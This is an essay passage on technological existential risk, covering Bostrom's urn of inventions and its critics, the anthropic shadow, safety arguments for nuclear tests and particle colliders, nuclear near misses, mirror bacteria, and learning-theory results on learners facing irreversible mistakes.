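*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many discoveries and disclosures that people now value began with somebody who ignored the majority. The concession matters for ordinary inventions, because people can usually limit the damage when the loner is wrong. It is less reassuring about irrecoverable errors, because even a hundred useful acts of defiance would not make up for a fatal one.

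### Whether white balls remove black ones

Deutsch thinks the urn analogy is wrong to treat the draws as independent. He told Walker that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black balls left. For example, someone who knows how diseases spread can resist germs that nobody has yet seen. He concluded that Bostrom's remedy is a recipe for totalitarianism and, worse, for the destruction of civilization, since only rapid growth of knowledge can save it.

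Nielsen gives a more general reason to think colours can change. How destructive a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building regulations. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it.

But a ball can also get darker after it is drawn, when a later discovery makes an old idea more dangerous. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. That knowledge is tolerable only because plutonium is hard to make and governments control it. If someone found an easy way to make plutonium, the same knowledge, which has done little harm so far, would become deadly. Something similar has already happened in biology. Nobody could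 make the polio virus from its genetic sequence until laboratories learned to assemble DNA from written sequences. In 2002, researchers in New York used this method to make the live virus.

So Deutsch's claim is true of some white balls and false of others. His argument requires the protective effect to be larger overall, and he expects this because fundamental knowledge prepares people for dangers they have not thought of. But it also enables them to create such dangers, as nuclear physics did. The protective effect probably varies by field. A century of medicine has made people much safer from infection, while eighty years of physics have produced no dependable defence against a large nuclear attack.

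Some urn models let the contents grow. In 2014 Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto and colleagues published *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, a study of how one new thing leads to another. In their urn, a person draws a ball, notes its colour, and returns it with ρ extra copies. If nobody has drawn that colour before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours that the urn has never held. The extra copies represent the tendency to repeat what is familiar, and the new colours represent possibilities that a discovery opens up. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after n draws grows roughly as

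n^(ν/ρ)

If ν is half of ρ, a hundred times as many draws produce only about ten times as many novelties. The model fitted records of how people edit Wikipedia, choose music online and use new words in texts.

The colours in this model stand only for different things, and none is harmful. If a fixed share of the new colours were black, the risk per draw would fall over time because novelties would become rarer. But the urn would never run out of new colours, so people who kept drawing would eventually reach a black one. In such an urn, drawing a white ball could also add black ones, a possibility that neither Bostrom's plain urn nor Deutsch's reply includes.

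### Searching the urn and mapping it

People do not usually draw from the urn at random. Nielsen argues that this undermines a popular reason for feeling safe, that most things have already occurred in nature. His example is Ice-9, a form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that turns all the water it touches into more Ice-9. According to the argument he disputes, if such a substance were easy to make, it would have formed by chance at some point in Earth's history and people would not exist.

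Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water well could ignore nearly all the arrangements and go straight to the promising ones. He doesn't think Ice-9 is likely, but he argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, which directs the search. Physicists, for example, built a nuclear bomb, which nature had never produced on Earth.

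To show how a danger can stay hidden, Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its sand is magnesium instead of silica, and a thin coat of magnesium oxide keeps each grain from reacting. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen. The fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet.

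Until they understood chemistry, the inhabitants would have thought such a disaster absurd, and their ignorance would have been their main protection. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the Earth is not covered in magnesium, but the example still shows that a world can be extremely vulnerable without its people having any reason to suspect it. It also makes Deutsch's advice look worse, because on that planet a little more knowledge would be fatal, although a lot more might save everyone.

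Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the extinction of civilization nearly inevitable, even under present conditions of policing and governance. He assumed something like it for most of his life, and thinks most people who work in science and technology still do, without arguing for it. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with other possibilities between them. They also use different thresholds of harm. If, under present conditions, some future invention were extremely likely to kill two billion people but very unlikely to end civilization, the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense but could still be friendly in Nielsen's.

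If people can search the urn, they may also be able to identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, and proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions each technology requires. Researchers would mark the dangerous branches, and governments could then decide what to do about them. He compares this to repairing a modern car, which a good mechanic can do without knowing everything about each of its tens of thousands of parts, as long as he knows what the main groups do and which are likely to fail.

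Engineers already make partial maps. In exploratory engineering, they work out which devices are compatible with known physics, even though nobody can build them yet. Aerospace planners use formal methods to rank possible technologies against conflicting criteria. Ćirković expects the objection that a complete map would be far too complicated, and replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte was sure that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris.

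These examples partly count against him, because they show that experts can be badly wrong about where technology is going, and the map would depend on such experts. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge also applies, since a mechanic knows cars that somebody has already designed. A map of what known physics allows would be useful for dangers like asteroid deflection or new reactor designs. But it would leave out anything that depends on undiscovered physics or biology, just as the magnesium planet's mapmakers would have left out fire.

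Having the map could also be dangerous. Nielsen worries that some technologies are like the demons in folk tales that appear when someone says their true name. After reading Taylor's remarks to McPhee, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman worked out such a bomb design himself. A public chart of the most dangerous unexplored branches would help careful people avoid them, but it would also show reckless people where to start. As in the unilateralist's curse, one reckless reader would be enough to cause harm.

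### What the models predict

Four simple models show that the disagreement has large consequences. In the first, every draw carries a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, as in an enormous urn where one ball in a thousand is black. In the second, the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 but shrinks by 1 per cent with each draw, which is one way to quantify Deutsch's reply. In the third, it grows by 1 per cent with each draw, as it might if more powerful technologies were more likely to be black. In the fourth, people know only that the first 1,000 draws were safe.

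| Model | Chance of surviving 1,000 draws | Chance of surviving 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| Chance shrinks by 1% with each draw | 90% | 90% |
| Chance grows by 1% with each draw | 0% | 0% |
| Laplace's rule, after 1,000 safe draws | 50% | 9% |

The first three models start with the same risk, and after ten draws nobody could tell them apart. The second levels off because its later risks add up to only about one chance in ten. In the third, people have about a 53 per cent chance of surviving the first 200 draws, but by the time the trend was obvious, they might have few safe draws left.

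The last row uses a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating a chance from a record of successes and failures. After n safe draws and no disasters, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m draws is

m / (n + m + 1)

The formula assumes that, before the first draw, every possible share of black balls was equally likely. RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applied the formula to real history and found that the answer depended on what counted as a draw. If people have drawn one ball a year since they began farming about 10,000 years ago, the formula gives a 1 per cent chance of extinction in the next century. Counting only the last 250 years raises the chance to 28 per cent. If a draw is one year of one person's life since 1750, the chance is 62 per cent, because so many people will be alive this century. If a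 draw is a billion dollars of economic output, it is about 90 per cent.

RobertHarling noticed that the size of the unit hardly matters, because the formula depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to n, which stays the same if a draw is two billion dollars instead of one. But the answer ranges from 1 to 90 per cent depending on whether people decide that years, lives or money best track the pace of invention. He warns against taking the figures literally, and concludes only that if most technological progress is still to come, the lack of disaster so far is not very comforting.

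A commenter on the post, Nuño Sempere, thought Laplace's rule tended to give probabilities that are too high, because it gives no real weight to the possibility that the urn holds no black balls. If people begin by thinking it equally likely that there are no black balls and that Laplace's assumption holds, then after 1,000 safe draws they should be 99.9 per cent sure that there are none. The chance of disaster in the next 1,000 draws is then about 1 in 2,000, compared with 50 per cent under Laplace's rule alone. The draws are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what people believed beforehand.

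Deutsch would reject all of these numbers. He told Walker that people should not estimate existential risks in this way, and he criticized Ord for putting the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He accepts a probability only if it comes from a good explanation of the process that produces the event. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but not the chance that something will arrive from far outside it. By this standard, nobody can assign a probability to drawing a black ball, since nobody has a theory of what determines an invention's colour. This is a fair criticism of calculations based on the urn, but it also leaves Deutsch unable to say how quickly white balls reduce the danger.

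### What a clean record can show

There may be a further problem with any clean record of survival, which is that only survivors can look at it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, a 2007 paper, illustrates the worry with a toy model. Let P be the chance that some catastrophe happens in a given stretch of the past, and Q the chance that the human line survives it. Among the histories in which people exist to look back, the share that contain the catastrophe is

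PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If the catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humans had a one in ten chance of surviving it, only 9 per cent of the histories in which humans survived would contain it. People who took their own past as typical would underestimate the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of more than five. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later called this effect the anthropic shadow. It resembles survivorship bias, as when people judge the risks of an activity by asking only those who lived through it.

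Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a stronger claim in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years, but they argued that observers would find themselves in such a lucky place even if a typical region of space were sterilized every thousand years. They therefore looked for evidence free of this bias. If sterilizing disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such natural disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

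In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks this worry is a mistake. He agrees that people could not have found their own extinction in the record. But what they should believe depends on their evidence, which includes the fact that life has survived for a very long time. That would be unlikely if fatal disasters were common, so it is a reason to think they are rare. However, among worlds that have survived this long, the record contains fewer disasters than one would expect from the true rate. Thomas calculates that the two effects cancel out, and that over a long enough period the observed rate is a reliable guide to the true one.

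Thomas explains the error with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, a fisher who catches only large fish learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks survival is like the second net. People can learn something from being here to look at the record, even though they could not have looked at it otherwise.

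A commenter called trammell gave a numerical example in a forum discussion of the paper. If people think the yearly risk of a fatal supervolcano is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, surviving one year should make them about 64 per cent confident in the lower figure, and surviving ten years 99.7 per cent confident. Their survival is good evidence even though they could not have observed their own deaths.

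Another critic objects that the anthropic shadow appears only if people make a very particular choice about which observers they count themselves among. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the same weakness led Bostrom to reject the doomsday argument, which also concludes that people underestimate their risk of extinction. The effect disappears under a rival approach that mostly avoids this choice.

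Thomas's argument seems right for volcanoes and asteroids, where the risk has been roughly constant for a very long time. It helps less with inventions. A history without catastrophe can show that few of the balls drawn so far were black, but in a long narrow urn those balls all came from near the top, and the ones further down may be different.

The anthropic shadow matters less for inventions too, at least on Bostrom's definition of a black ball, which includes inventions that kill 15 per cent of humanity. Harling pointed out that a disaster well short of extinction would leave plenty of people to record it. No invention has killed that large a share of humanity since 1945, and survivorship bias can't explain why we haven't seen one do so. This is evidence that the technologies of the past eighty years were not black balls of the most immediate kind.

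Near misses can provide evidence about risk even when the record contains no disasters. Bostrom cites a study of nuclear incidents that put the chance of avoiding a war between the superpowers during the Cold War at less than 50 per cent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried between a one in three and a one in two chance of nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had been very low throughout. These judgements all start from the same fact, that no such war occurred, but they differ over how the crises would have ended if a few people had acted differently.

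### What would decide between the models

Since the totals are such weak evidence, better evidence would have to come from how particular inventions became dangerous. Historians could check how often experts had a usable warning before a harmful technology arrived, and how often they raised false alarms about harmless ones. If good warnings were common, people can feel the texture of the balls, and differential development and at least a rough version of Ćirković's map are practical. If most dangers arrived without usable warning, as the mousepox virus did, people would have to rely on responding after a discovery.

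Another useful measure is the gap between attack and defence within a single field. In biology, researchers could compare how long it takes to modify a virus with how long it takes to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, and see whether the gap is closing. Deutsch's reply requires the gap to keep closing fast enough that the remaining risks add up to a small total, which is hard to sustain over long periods. The number of people who can use a dangerous technique also matters. A technique that only a few governments can afford is a smaller problem than one that thousands of graduate students can follow, even if both do the same damage.

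The answers may differ too much between fields for a single urn to represent them all. The few people who understood nuclear fission had clear warning of its dangers. Nobody has since found a good defence against the bomb, but its materials are so hard to make that only nine states have it. In biology, defences are far better, but far more people have access to the technology and the warning signs are harder to recognise. Evidence that one of these fields is becoming safer would be weak evidence about the other.

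## Whether fatal mistakes can be found without making them

Someone who can tell that a ball is black before drawing it has found a fatal mistake without making it. Popper thought people could do this, and his reason is the best reply to the strong claim that error correction can't help against a mistake nobody survives.

### Theories that die in our place

Popper compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection. An amoeba that moves towards a poison dies of its mistake, but a scientist can write a mistaken idea down, look for reasons to reject it, and give it up unharmed. Popper advised us to let our theories "die in our stead". A bad plan is already an error before anybody carries it out, so people can correct it without acting on it.

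But we eliminate a theory only by refuting it, and nobody can run the most direct test of a fatal mistake. Popper's reply still works because a theory has many consequences, and usually only a few are dangerous to check. For example, anyone who believes that a bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere must also believe certain things about how often nitrogen nuclei react and how fast hot air loses energy, and physicists can test those beliefs safely.

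According to Popper, even a theory that has passed every test remains a guess. This does little harm in most of science, because someone can refute the theory later. But when a mistake would be fatal, people have to act on the guess, and the disaster itself may be what refutes it. So they need to know how far they can trust substitutes for a fatal trial, such as calculations, small-scale tests, similar cases and near misses.

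### Calculating whether the air would burn

In August 1946 the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained in a Los Alamos report why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Scientists at the laboratory had discussed the question before the first nuclear test, a year earlier. A nuclear fire could spread through the air only if each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost. Most of the danger came from nitrogen, and nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide.

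The three physicists dealt with this gap by deliberately overestimating the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows, and that each reaction releases more energy than it probably would. Even under these assumptions, the hot air lost energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at a little over a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to that temperature, and another effect would have drained energy even faster in a fireball that large.

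A worst-case calculation can be trusted without exact data if its assumptions really are the worst and it covers every way the disaster could happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were not sure they had covered every way, because there remained a distant possibility that the air might burn by some less simple process. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

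In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, asked what would have to change for a runaway reaction in the oceans to be possible. They found that it would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. This is more reassuring than a bare statement that the oceans are safe, because it shows how wrong the physicists would have to be for the danger to be real.

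### Castle Bravo and the limits of small tests

A small test can expose a fault only if the fault also appears on a small scale. If a danger begins at some threshold, every test below it will look safe. The results can be misleading even without a threshold, because engineers often change something else when they build the larger version.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, and the bomb released 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The United States had successfully exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, but that test was a poor guide because the device used liquid fuel, while Bravo used a new solid fuel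 containing lithium.

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects the decades-old explanation that the designers went wrong by overlooking reactions in lithium-7, the more common form of lithium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) had used that explanation as an example of how a model can leave out a vital factor. Bates and Chadwick, both at Los Alamos, found with modern computer codes that lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. They suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

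The mistaken explanation was plausible because the scientists had found a real error. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fuel for the bomb, rose more than sixfold, but the correction did not account for the doubled yield. People can therefore survive an error, investigate it and still learn the wrong lesson. Trial and error is better than foresight at revealing that something is wrong, but it isn't always better at identifying the mistake.

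### Colliders and cosmic rays

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions might create strange matter or a black hole that would consume the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, replied that similar collisions had already happened naturally without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays have struck the atmosphere for billions of years, some of them with more energy than the collider's particles.

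A natural experiment is a good guide only if it resembles the planned one in the ways that matter. Anything dangerous that a cosmic ray made would probably fly off at great speed, whereas two beams meeting head-on in a collider could leave behind something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists who assessed an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any lumps of strange matter from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to calculate that the collider's risk was below two in a billion for each year it ran.

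The American collider had run for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument did not account for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. The example is less clear than they thought, because Thomas has since argued that no such correction is needed. The correction also lowered the estimate, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not always reveal more danger.

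The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes the collider made would be harmless even if physicists were wrong about evaporation. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should still keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no ill effect. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

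Outside checks can also make an argument more reliable. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a separate panel of five physicists examined both safety studies for CERN's governing council. The panel's independence was limited because it came from CERN's own advisory committee. Mangano had also worked on both studies. Ord and colleagues recommend a stronger check, in which one team tries to estimate the risk objectively and another tries to show that the danger is real.

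### Allowing for a flawed argument

A safety review can estimate the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

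The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In words, the total risk is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by its chance.

Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. Then

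(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the review's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. More precise calculations would barely change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Geneva collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that number still gives a total of about one in ten million.

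A second argument helps much more. If it is as reliable as the first, and the two share nothing that could make both fail, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Possible flaws then add only one in ten billion to the risk. This is why the layered argument about black holes is stronger than a single long one. But if both arguments use the same theory, a mistake in that theory could ruin both.

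Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases, despite having every reason to be careful. Errors are also more likely in long arguments. The strange-matter calculation had about thirty steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. These figures come from different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to a collider review, but they make a one in a billion chance of error very hard to believe.

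The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and asked for further analysis before the collider started.

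They may have been too demanding. A flaw in a safety argument leaves people with their other reasons for thinking the danger real or unreal, but does not itself create a danger. For black holes, those other reasons were weak. The formula shows which number the reviewers have to defend but cannot supply it. Ord and colleagues face a similar problem in answering the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that, without a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible.

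They also admit that their paper may contain errors, and its account of Castle Bravo seems to be wrong. Their main argument still holds, because the calculations were off by a factor of two whatever the cause.

### Learning from nuclear close calls

A near miss is valuable because it involves the real system under real conditions. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack after a training scenario got into the live computers. Officers checked other sensors, which showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles when sunlight was reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

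The fact that no war followed supports only a rough estimate of the danger. Suppose there were twenty such incidents, each with the same chance of starting a war. If that chance was 10 per cent, the world had about a 12 per cent chance of getting through all twenty. At 1 per cent, it had an 82 per cent chance, and at 0.1 per cent, a 98 per cent chance. Survival is good evidence against the highest figure, but it barely distinguishes between the other two, and that difference matters a great deal when a war might end civilization.

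The details are more useful than the total. In 1979 several independent sensors stood between the false alarm and a launch, while in 1983 much depended on one man's judgement. Investigators can work out which barriers failed, which held, and whether the same fault could have defeated them all. The United States built a separate site for testing warning software after the 1979 alarm, so people corrected that error without a nuclear war. But they can learn this way only if governments record close calls honestly and let others study them.

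People can also mistake a near miss for proof of safety. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged seals of the type used on *Challenger*, and some officials were reassured because the seals had held. Feynman compared this to a Russian roulette player feeling safer after each empty chamber. The engineers at the company that made the boosters drew the opposite conclusion. Price recounts that about six months before the launch that killed the crew, they predicted a catastrophe in a memo to their managers.

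### Mirror bacteria

Biologists may have recognized one potentially fatal mistake, creating mirror bacteria, well before anybody could make it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. In known life, DNA is almost always right-handed and proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, predators and viruses rely on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognize or attack it.

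In December 2024, Kate Adamala and other researchers, 38 in all from ten countries, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they wanted nobody to create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger was not real. Some of them had worked towards making mirror life themselves, and according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they did not believe anyone was still actively trying.

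This is close to what Popper had in mind, because researchers gave up a plan after criticism and no organism had to escape first. It counts strongly against the claim that only experience can reveal a fatal mistake. But nobody has shown that the danger is as great as the group fears. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, lists important gaps in the evidence. Participants disagreed about how immune systems would respond, and did not know whether mirror bacteria could find enough food in the wild or whether anything would eat them.

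Scientists could study some of this safely by exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to individual mirror molecules, which many participants considered useful for medicine and not very risky. Research is harder to separate from the danger as it gets closer to a living cell. One participant suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, might be a "red line" because it could open the way to a system that copies itself. Others thought that large technical obstacles would remain even then. A complete test of the warning would require making the organism, so people who heed it may never know for certain whether it was right. They could later return to useful research they gave up because of a false alarm, but they might not be able to recover from ignoring a correct warning.

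In late 2026 mirror life still did not exist. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years. Most experts who have spoken publicly agree that making it would be a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments.

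Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable warning signs, so watching and adjusting would provide little protection. The first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. On this view, even a small-scale test could be fatal, because bacteria multiply and a small population could spread across the world.

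### When foresight fails

People can't correct a plan for a danger that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues found no early theoretical paper on black holes at the Geneva collider that treated them as a hazard. The main reason was that the physicists assumed the holes would evaporate. In 2001 two physicists suggested using accelerators to test that assumption, and critics then began to ask what would happen if the holes didn't evaporate. The theorists knew enough to ask this earlier but had no particular reason to.

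Involving people from other fields helps reveal fatal mistakes in advance because they do not share the same assumptions. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm for mirror bacteria faded once synthetic biologists discussed the idea with scientists in other fields. Outsiders can also raise false alarms. Before an underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who was not a nuclear specialist, worried that the explosion might set off a reaction in the sea. He was wrong about the sea, but he also warned that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen far beyond familiar conditions.

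People may also ask the right question but leave the decisive factor out of the answer. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet, so neither Kelvin nor a review team using the same physics would have found the omission by checking the calculation. Separate lines of evidence offer a better chance of finding such errors, and geologists who studied the slow build-up of rock did suspect that the Earth was older.

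The people who foresee a danger may also not be the ones who could cause it, or may be only some of them. A laboratory that recognizes a danger can cancel its own experiment but not a rival's. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think somebody might still build mirror life after rejecting the warnings, trusting in containment or hoping for a weapon that its owner could control. They therefore want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work openly with China on assessing the risks. They reject secrecy because it could make each side suspect the other and start a race that both have reason to avoid. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as well as everyone else, which gives rivals a stronger reason to cooperate than they had over the atomic bomb. But only governments that believe the warning will act on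 that reason, and they would have to believe it without seeing the disaster happen.

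## What learning theory proves about mistakes that cannot be undone

Physicists could rule out a fire in the atmosphere because they already knew a good deal about atomic nuclei. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, often studies learners that start out knowing almost nothing and must learn by trial and error. If every mistake is recoverable, theorists can prove that some simple methods eventually do about as well as anyone could. Those proofs no longer hold if a single mistake can be final, and theorists have begun to work out what else a learner needs in that case.

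### How theorists model trial and error

The learner may be a program, a robot or a person. At each step it is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and chooses an action. The action brings a reward, say a number between 0 and 1, and takes the learner to another state. At the start, the learner doesn't know which actions lead where. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Regret is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. The learner has to make some mistakes to learn anything, so nobody expects regret to be zero. Theorists ask that it grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, it is about 10 after 100 steps (0.1 per step) and about 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step).

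A learner can usually achieve this by trying every action often enough to see which ones work, and then mostly repeating the best. Early mistakes hardly matter in the long run, provided that each does only limited harm. Theorists usually ensure this by assuming that the learner can get back to any state from any other, or that it goes back to the start after each attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious approach, which compares the learner only with the best that anyone could do from the learner's present position. By that standard, a learner that has ruined itself counts as performing perfectly well, because no action could improve its situation.

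A trap is a state from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes. Once the learner enters one, its regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does next. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that sufficiently general learning methods designed for a world with resets will eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulation, but it rules the methods out for surgery or flying a spacecraft.

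### The two buttons

Suppose a learner can press only one of two buttons, and only once. In one possible world, button A brings a reward of 1 at every later step and button B brings 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which world it is in. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter used a case like this, with one choice leading to heaven and the other to hell, to show why he could not promise that his ideal learning machine would do well in every environment.

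Let p be the chance that the learner presses A. Over T steps, its expected regret is

(1 − p) × T in the world where A is good

p × T in the world where B is good

The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. The learner can do no better than toss a coin, which loses T/2 on average in either world. More time does not help, because after one press the learner knows which world it is in but can no longer use that knowledge. If it could press again at every step, it would lose at most one point finding this out.

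A learner with good reason to think that A was the right button could press it. But the learner would need to have that reason beforehand, because it could not come from pressing the buttons.

### A learner that has to try everything

The two-button problem judges the learner by regret, which might seem too demanding because it compares the learner with somebody who chose correctly from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied a more modest goal. An asymptotically optimal learner only has to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it has got to, so a learner stuck in a trap qualifies. But it must do this in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so it cannot rule out any of them in advance. They also assumed that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning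 no course of action that keeps reward close to the maximum for ever.

Under these assumptions, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event occurs or the learner eventually stops having any recognizable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself. As an example, they note that mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the means.

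The proof shows that such a learner has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action 1,000 times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Now imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one, except that the 1,001st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. Nothing the learner has seen rules this world out. If the learner is in this second world, it is missing the maximum reward and so is not acting optimally. It therefore has to make the 1,001st attempt, and the same reasoning applies to every later attempt.

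If each attempt has at least a chance ε of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which falls towards zero. When ε is 1 per cent, the learner has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

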